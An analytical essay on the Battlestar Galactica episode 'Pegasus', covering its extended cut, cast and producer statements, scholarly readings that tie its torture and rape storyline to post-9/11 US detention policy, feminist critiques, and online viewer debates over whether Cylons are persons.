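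Another restored exchange makes the case against Gina much stronger. Baltar asks that Gina be allowed to wash, eat properly and have clothes. Cain replies that the prisoner's comfort doesn't interest her, and that Gina killed "over 800" of the crew by helping Cylons to board. That number comes from Gina's accuser and includes everyone who died after the boarding. DVD viewers heard it more than a year before "Razor", while broadcast viewers had only Thorne's figure of seven.

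The longer version also shows both crews more favorably at first. Cain tells Adama it is good to see him, and her crew sends over spare parts and star charts. Later, Helo pulls rank on the men who have been boasting about the rapes, and they apologize, which is a more direct protest than the women's walking out. A viewer's review on Remote Wanderings (2006) praises the restored material for its "texture" and notes that Moore and Eick use the same word in their commentary. Moore said in 2005 that he preferred the longer cut, but he was talking about its richer relationships, so his preference isn't evidence of what he wanted for the rape scene. Set Condition One's *Episode 10* (2020), a fan podcast, strongly recommends the shorter cut to most viewers.

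### What the actors said

Helfer prepared for the part by reading about post-traumatic stress, and lost a few pounds, according to Battlestar Wiki's *Tricia Helfer*. An early draft of "Resurrection Ship" had Gina in Baltar's arms, kissing him. Helfer told the writers that a woman who had been through gang rape and torture wouldn't want that, and Moore says he knew at once that she was right. In the finished scene, Gina and Baltar only hold hands. This change is some of the best evidence of how the makers thought about Gina, because viewers can see it and it came from an actor asking what such an experience would do to a person.

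Helfer has described the set as unusually collaborative. In Daily Dragon's *BSG*, a report of a convention panel, she recalled that writers and directors often warned actors when a difficult scene was coming. In an interview five years after the series ended, Uproxx's *Tricia Helfer talks the lasting impact of 'Battlestar Galactica'*, she said that people had told her Gina's story helped them through a hard time. Some had been in the military, and others had "had something happen to them". Because these viewers chose to approach her, their accounts can't show how the story affected survivors in general, only that it meant something to some of them.

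Three other actors defended the assault scene in interviews that Battlestar Wiki reprints. Edward James Olmos, who played Adama, advised anyone upset by it to turn off the television, because the series was only going to get worse. His warning hardly answered people who objected to the use of rape in the story. Douglas insisted Moore wouldn't add such a scene for ratings, and complained that people who accept shootings and stabbings on television are outraged by a glimpse of a body.

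Mary McDonnell, who played Roslin, took the objection more seriously. She disliked how often mainstream television showed women being raped and killed, and thought this could teach viewers to accept it. But she thought it was different when a series showed it rarely and made it hard to watch. Battlestar Galactica would have a problem, she added, if it did this all the time. She was glad that the scene upset people, and said she respected both them and its writers.

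All three spoke between December 2005 and January 2006, when the series was returning from its break and its actors had good reason to defend it. They were also defending the broadcast version. Douglas's argument that the rape "had not totally begun" in what aired does not apply to the DVD version.

### The claim to send no message

In 2008, three law professors, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, interviewed Moore and Eick for their blog. Explaining Thrace's interrogation of Leoben in "Flesh and Bone", Moore asked, "Is there anything morally wrong about beating a machine?" and wondered whether a person could ignore it if the machine screamed, cried and bled. He said the writers had tried hard not to send any message about torture, and wanted to put viewers in the room, make them uncomfortable, and leave them unsure whose side they were on.

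This is a fair account of a ticking-bomb story, but it fits "Pegasus" much less well, since the men who raped Gina had no such excuse. Moore's own podcast counts against him here, because he was pleased with two choices that push the audience toward disgust. When a crewman whoops during the boasting, Moore says it makes you want to reach through the lens and kill him, and that it "works so well". He also approved of the women's exit, which Rymer added during filming, because it didn't seem right for them to stand there listening to jokes about a gang rape.

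His claim to be neutral is more convincing when it comes to Cain. In January 2006 he insisted that she wasn't a black-hatted villain, and said she had achieved everything she set out to do except survive. Eick was blunter in 2008, calling her "a war criminal, basically", for whom human rights meant nothing in wartime. He linked her to a recklessness he had felt in America after the September 11, 2001, attacks, but denied that the series used literal metaphors.

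Moore also qualified the claim, telling Solove and colleagues that the show wasn't trying to be neutral about everything and had messages and themes throughout. In the January podcast, he had said that Adama's line about being worthy of survival was a moment when the series "does have a point of view".

The makers' neutrality about what Cylons are is also doubtful. In another part of the interview with Solove, Hoffman and Desai, Moore said that the series was about what it means to be a person. He said that the Cylons claim to have souls, and asked who can say they don't. But he also said that as the series developed, the writers had started treating them as "human in all but name". He was looking back over three seasons, so this can't be dated exactly to "Pegasus", but it agrees with what he said about Gina in 2005 and with Helfer's note on the script. The writers left viewers to argue about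 Fisk's claim, but they wrote Gina as a human victim.

Adama took longer to see Sharon as a person. According to Moore, this happened during the year after the settlement of New Caprica, when Adama had spare time and would sit in her cell and talk. Nearly all of this happened off screen, which Moore admits was "a bit of a cheat". Moore's timeline also means that Adama didn't yet think of Sharon as a person when he apologized to her in sickbay.

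## What scholars, critics and viewers argued

Scholars and viewers have often read "Pegasus" as a comment on how the United States treated its prisoners after the attacks of September 11, 2001. John Ip, a law scholar at the University of Auckland, gives the fullest version of this reading in *Two Narratives of Torture* (2009). He describes two accounts of torture that competed in American public life between 2001 and 2008. In the first, torture is an ugly necessity that saves lives, and people usually defend it with the ticking-bomb scenario. Its popular form was the Fox series *24*, in which the agent Jack Bauer tortures suspects to stop attacks. In the second, torture is unreliable and hard to contain, and Ip takes *Battlestar Galactica* as its popular form.

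### Two prisoners and two methods

"Pegasus" has no ticking bomb. The two captives know a lot about Cylons in general but not necessarily what the enemy will do next, which Ip thinks is closer to the position of the most valuable American detainees. He points out that Sharon, whom Galactica's crew treats humanely, gives them intelligence and, in the previous episode, saves the ship from a computer virus. Gina tells her torturers nothing, but she explains the resurrection ship after Baltar has fed and clothed her.

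Ip likens this contrast to a quarrel between the FBI, which preferred to build rapport with prisoners, and the CIA. One of his examples is Ibn al-Sheikh al-Libi, an early al Qaeda captive. FBI agents reportedly got on well enough with al-Libi to learn of a plot, never carried out, against the American embassy in Aden. The CIA thought he was holding back and sent him to Egypt, where he claimed under torture that Iraq had trained al Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons. He withdrew the claim in 2004, but by then the Bush administration had used it to help justify the Iraq war.

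Unlike al-Libi's case, Gina's is not evidence about interrogation, because writers decided what she would say. Ip claims only that the series portrays torture as ineffective, but her story fits even that claim less neatly than he suggests. She identifies the ship because its destruction will let her die for good, and she wants to die because of what the crew did to her. Pinedo recognizes this motive and still counts the scene as a success for rapport. A defender of torture could reply that the torture worked, because without it Gina would have had no reason to betray her own side.

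That reply wouldn't be much use to an interrogator, because Thorne got no answers and nobody could have planned for Gina's despair to make her want the same ship destroyed. But it does mean that Baltar's kindness only partly explains why she talked. He gave her someone to confide in after the torture had given her the reason to do so.

Sharon's cooperation isn't clear evidence for humane treatment either. In her September 2005 post *Dear Ronald D. Moore*, on the blog Asking the Wrong Questions, Abigail Nussbaum wrote that Sharon was on the humans' side only because she loved Helo. Galactica's leaders hadn't always treated Sharon well, yet she kept helping them. Dan Hartland, reviewing the season in Strange Horizons (2006), recalls that Adama had once tried to kill her and that Roslin had been ready to put her out of an airlock. The two prisoners differ in so many ways that comparing them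 can't show what humane treatment achieves. Ip also describes a later episode in which Galactica's leaders hold Baltar and try sleep deprivation, a mock execution and a hallucinogenic drug. When these fail, they send in a former aide to pose as his friend, which also fails.

### How torture spreads

Ip's argument that torture spreads is more convincing. At first, the humans in the series torture only Cylons, so the practice marks the boundary between the two. Ip notes that the ancient Greeks and Romans similarly reserved torture for slaves, barbarians and foreigners. In the Algerian war, reports of French torture caused an international outcry only after the French had begun torturing Europeans. On Pegasus, crewmen cross the boundary when they beat Helo and Tyrol for killing Thorne. Ip calls it the "next logical step" to treat a Cylon's sympathizers as one has treated Cylons. Men on any ship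 might have attacked those who had just killed their comrade, so the beating alone is weak evidence for Ip's view. The crewmen's use of Thorne's own techniques supports it better.

Fisk stops the beating because he thinks the crewmen are torturing the wrong people, not because he objects to torture. Ip connects this with the Bush administration's descriptions of detainees as "aliens" and "faceless terrorists", which made them seem to fall outside ordinary moral concern. The United Nations Convention against Torture permits no exceptions, even in war, but it protects persons. An official who can't argue for an exception may find it easier to argue that the prisoner isn't a person, as Fisk does when he says that nobody can rape a machine.

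An ethics teacher, writing in Melancholic Feminista's *Battlestar Galactica and Torture* (2006), suggests that torture might change a whole ship because people who take part have to suppress their own sympathy, and then can't bear to have anyone around who still shows it. A ship that practices torture therefore needs absolute obedience. This describes Pegasus well, although "Razor" puts the harsh discipline before the torture. Doux Reviews blames Cain's dictatorial command for the crew's decline, which fits the chronology better.

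### Power, pleasure and "24"

Pinedo doubts that torturers are mainly after information. She draws on Elaine Scarry, who describes interrogation in *The Body in Pain* as a pretext and torture as a way for an insecure regime to display its power. The theory suits Gina's case well, because Cain's ship had just suffered a terrible defeat and her crew went on abusing a prisoner who told them nothing. It suits Sharon's less well, because Cain does want to know what the mysterious Cylon ship is for.

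In "24", by contrast, Bauer usually gets a true answer within minutes and stops as soon as he has it. He takes no pleasure in torture, and nearly all his victims are men. Pinedo notes that when he uses a live wire on one of them, he applies it to the man's chest. She thinks this avoidance of anything sexual makes "24" less truthful, and points to Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Susan Sontag had observed that the soldiers' photographs of the abuse were mixed with their amateur pornography. The boasting men in "Pegasus" are much more like those soldiers than like Bauer.

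Pinedo also offers a small piece of evidence that the makers had the Bush administration in mind. Cain keeps no chair at her desk. Moore's podcast associates this habit with John Bolton, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, while ABC News attributed it to the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld.

Nussbaum thought the parallel with current events was hurting the series. She wrote that the humanoid Cylons made perfect sense as stand-ins for America's enemies, but that the writers wanted viewers to accept them as people and pity them without facing the implication that, if Cylons are people, they knowingly committed genocide. She had yet to see one show remorse. She found no excuse for Cain's treatment of Gina, but she wished someone had reminded the imaginary Six, when she was outraged in the cell, that she had been known to kill babies.

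Her complaint is reasonable, but Gina's guilt also makes the story a harder test of a viewer's principles, because it is easy to oppose the torture of an innocent person. Soon after the broadcast, a viewer in the Straight Dope message board thread *Battlestar Galactica 2.10* asked whether people could "be revolted by Abu Ghraib" without taking the terrorists' side. The same viewer worried that some of the audience would insist on a side to root for, and mentioned a poster on another site who thought Moore was trying to justify rape as a military tactic.

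### The dispute over showing rape

Some critics objected to the way the series used women but not to its politics. In Asking the Wrong Questions' *Lamest. Feminist Icon. Ever* (January 2006), Nussbaum wrote that in sexual humiliation, "the men are seduced and the women are raped." She had already complained that Cain's arrival completed the series' set of stock female villains, and she now added that Cain was the only woman viewers had seen in the Pegasus crew.

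Hartland had raised similar questions in a review of the season's first four episodes, but had decided to wait and see. He stopped waiting after the next episode, "The Farm", in which Cylons wire captive women into machines for breeding. He asked why human men in the series got to sleep with beautiful Cylons while human women were turned into equipment. He also scoffed at Sharon's rescue by two charging men. But he mostly defended "Pegasus". He considered whether the victim should have been a man, but rejected the idea because the scene would make dramatic sense only with a character viewers already knew. He thought the episode was really about what happens when people stop seeing each other as individuals, and that it suffered more from hurried pacing than from prejudice.

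His defense explains why the prisoner has Six's face, but not why the crew's abuse had to be sexual. Viewers had already seen a male Cylon, Leoben, tortured with no hint of rape. One poster in the Straight Dope thread asked whether anyone would have cared if Leoben had faced rape instead, and called the scenes "a cheap trick". The poster argued that a crew that truly saw Cylons as machines would have taken Gina apart to see how she worked, and that the writers could have shown her with stitches in her scalp and her limbs gone. Another poster admitted that a prisoner whose brain was "being methodically dissected" probably wouldn't have had any effect. If that reaction was common, the writers chose rape partly because it would disturb an audience used to other kinds of violence.

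Juliet Lapidos made the best-known attack in "Chauvinist Pigs in Space", published in Slate in 2009, shortly before the series ended. Tiger Beatdown's *The TV show that had ALL the complex and strong female characters* (2011) quotes her complaint that the main female characters "are all dying, dead, or not human". She thought this sent a troubling, if unintentional, message that human women couldn't cope when life got hard. Bitch Flicks, a feminist film site, recalls similar comments on message boards and blogs that year. Lapidos also objected to "casual threats of rape" throughout the series. She accepted that the writers didn't condone rape, but thought they brought it up too often without comment, and only ever as a threat to women.

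Brad East answered her on the day of the final episode, in an essay on Slant. He argued that rape in the series nearly always grows out of hatred between humans and Cylons. His examples include both prisoners in "Pegasus" and the Cylons' attempt to make Thrace bear a child. He thought these showed what people do once they regard an enemy as inhuman, and he found it odd to ask for an equal number of male victims.

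East is partly right about "Pegasus". The episode doesn't treat the rapes casually, and the writers comment on them through the women who walk out, Helo and Tyrol, and Baltar's horror. But hatred of Cylons explains only why the victims are Cylons, not why they are all women, since male Cylons were available too. East concedes that choosing only women might be chauvinist, but says that this misses the point. He also overstates what Cain did when he says that she ordered the rapes. In "Razor", she tells Thorne to be "as creative as you feel you need to be", which leaves the choice to him and makes her responsible for what he chose.

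Other defenders point to the aftermath. Mark Watches (2011), a first-time viewer's blog, praises the second half of "Resurrection Ship" for emphasizing how badly the torture has hurt Gina, whatever the humans think about Cylons. The blogger was also moved by the imaginary Six begging Baltar not to use her story to win Gina over. This attention to lasting harm is a real strength, since many television characters recover from violence by the next episode and Gina never does. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Moore's account suggests that the writers first thought of her suffering as a way to change Baltar.

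Tiger Beatdown answered Lapidos differently. The writer didn't think that making the most interesting women Cylons demeaned them, because she often identified with the Cylons and saw their war as a response to years of oppression. A commenter disagreed about the war, pointing out that the Cylons had been free for forty years when they attacked.

### Cain and Gina as lovers

"Razor" gave critics another reason to object. The Tiger Beatdown essay criticizes the series for a "staggering absence of queerness" and names only one exception, the officer Felix Gaeta. Readers quickly added two more. One of them described Gaeta as perhaps the third "Evil Queer" on the series, after Cain and, more sympathetically, Gina. The complaint has some force, since Cain and Gina, who were lovers, both kill people and die violently, and the series had few other gay characters to offset that pattern.

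Cain's affair with Gina also complicates the political reading. "Razor" shows Cain authorizing the abuse, which makes the comparison with official American policy much closer, but it also gives her the motives of a betrayed lover. Officials in Washington approved harsh interrogations without any such motive, and a viewer who attributes Gina's torture to heartbreak may miss the comparison.

### What viewers wrote

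Online posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and no survey of the wider audience's response to "Pegasus" seems to exist. Some idea of the mood comes from a December 2005 poll, cited by Ip, in which 61 percent of Americans surveyed said that torture was justified at least on rare occasions.

Viewers began arguing about Gina on the night of the broadcast. In the DVD Talk forum thread *Battlestar Galactica, "Pegasus" 9/24/05* (2005), one viewer was surprised that a female admiral would allow a gang rape on her ship. Early the next morning, another replied that Cylons were machines, "just like toasters", and that nobody worries about how their friends treat their cars. This viewer asked whether it would be gang rape if ten men had sex with the same blow-up doll. The viewer ended by asking whether people who pitied a machine on television would approve of using cattle prods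 on real terrorism suspects, and so may have been testing other viewers' consistency as well as defending the crew.

Two viewers replied within hours. The first argued that men who learned to enjoy raping a Cylon might go on to rape human women. The second asked whether it would be acceptable to rape and torture human clones who could think and feel pain. This viewer considered Cylons engineered weapons and didn't expect much restraint from their interrogators, but thought the way to disable a weapon was to destroy it. The clone example is the better answer to the doll comparison because it shows that something manufactured can still have feelings.

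On Straight Dope, a viewer wrote that Cylons had no rights because they were property, like dogs and toasters. Someone pointed out that the law forbids cruelty to dogs, even by their owners. Another warned that people are easily fooled, citing ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s that some users believed understood them. One viewer imagined Sharon's tears as the output of a routine for "acting hurt and helpless".

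Others in the Straight Dope thread distrusted this reasoning. One wrote that asking how anyone knows a Cylon has emotions was a poor place to start, because the same question could be used to deny rights to anybody. Another compared the crew's attitude to slavery, apartheid and Jim Crow segregation in the American South, and argued that the humans plainly acknowledged Cylon pain in practice while denying it in theory. The comparison aptly describes how the crew excuses itself, but it can't settle what Cylons are, because slaveholders were wrong about people whose humanity was never in real doubt.

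The viewers who most emphasized the Cylons' genocide of humans did not say that it justified rape. The viewer who called Cylons property denied saying that humans should rape or torture them, but found it "ridiculous" to quibble over the morality of harming inanimate objects. This viewer also thought that equating the two sides' injuries diminished human suffering. Another could pity Gina but still wanted Baltar to tell the imaginary Six to shut up, on the grounds that a mass murderer had no right to be indignant.

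Cain also had defenders, though on a narrower point that doesn't make the treatment of the prisoners lawful. One viewer thought she was within her rights to try Helo and Tyrol quickly and sentence them to death, since the fleet was at war and Adama himself had earlier shut down a tribunal. Another replied that Helo and Tyrol had been preventing a rape that no officer should have permitted, and that Cain hadn't mentioned any medical report on how Thorne died.

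The episode changed some minds about Sharon. A newcomer on DVD Talk who had just watched the whole series in one run had never cared about her, but "really felt for her" during the assault.

### Acclaim and influence

Reviewers and award voters liked the episode. Epsicokhan (2005) gave it four out of four stars in *Jammer's Review*, and it was nominated for a Hugo, one of science fiction's main honors. Helfer won a Leo Award, a prize for film and television made in British Columbia.

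"24" had a larger audience than *Battlestar Galactica* and, on Ip's evidence, far more effect on real interrogators. Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at Guantánamo Bay, recalled that Jack Bauer "gave people lots of ideas". In November 2006, the dean of the West Point military academy met the makers of "24" because he was finding it harder to persuade cadets that American forces should respect the law when their enemies didn't. Ip's evidence of *Battlestar Galactica*'s influence is mainly press coverage and law professors' blog posts about the show.

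In March 2009, the week the series ended, the United Nations held a panel on it in New York with Moore, Eick, Olmos and McDonnell. The subjects included human rights and terrorism.
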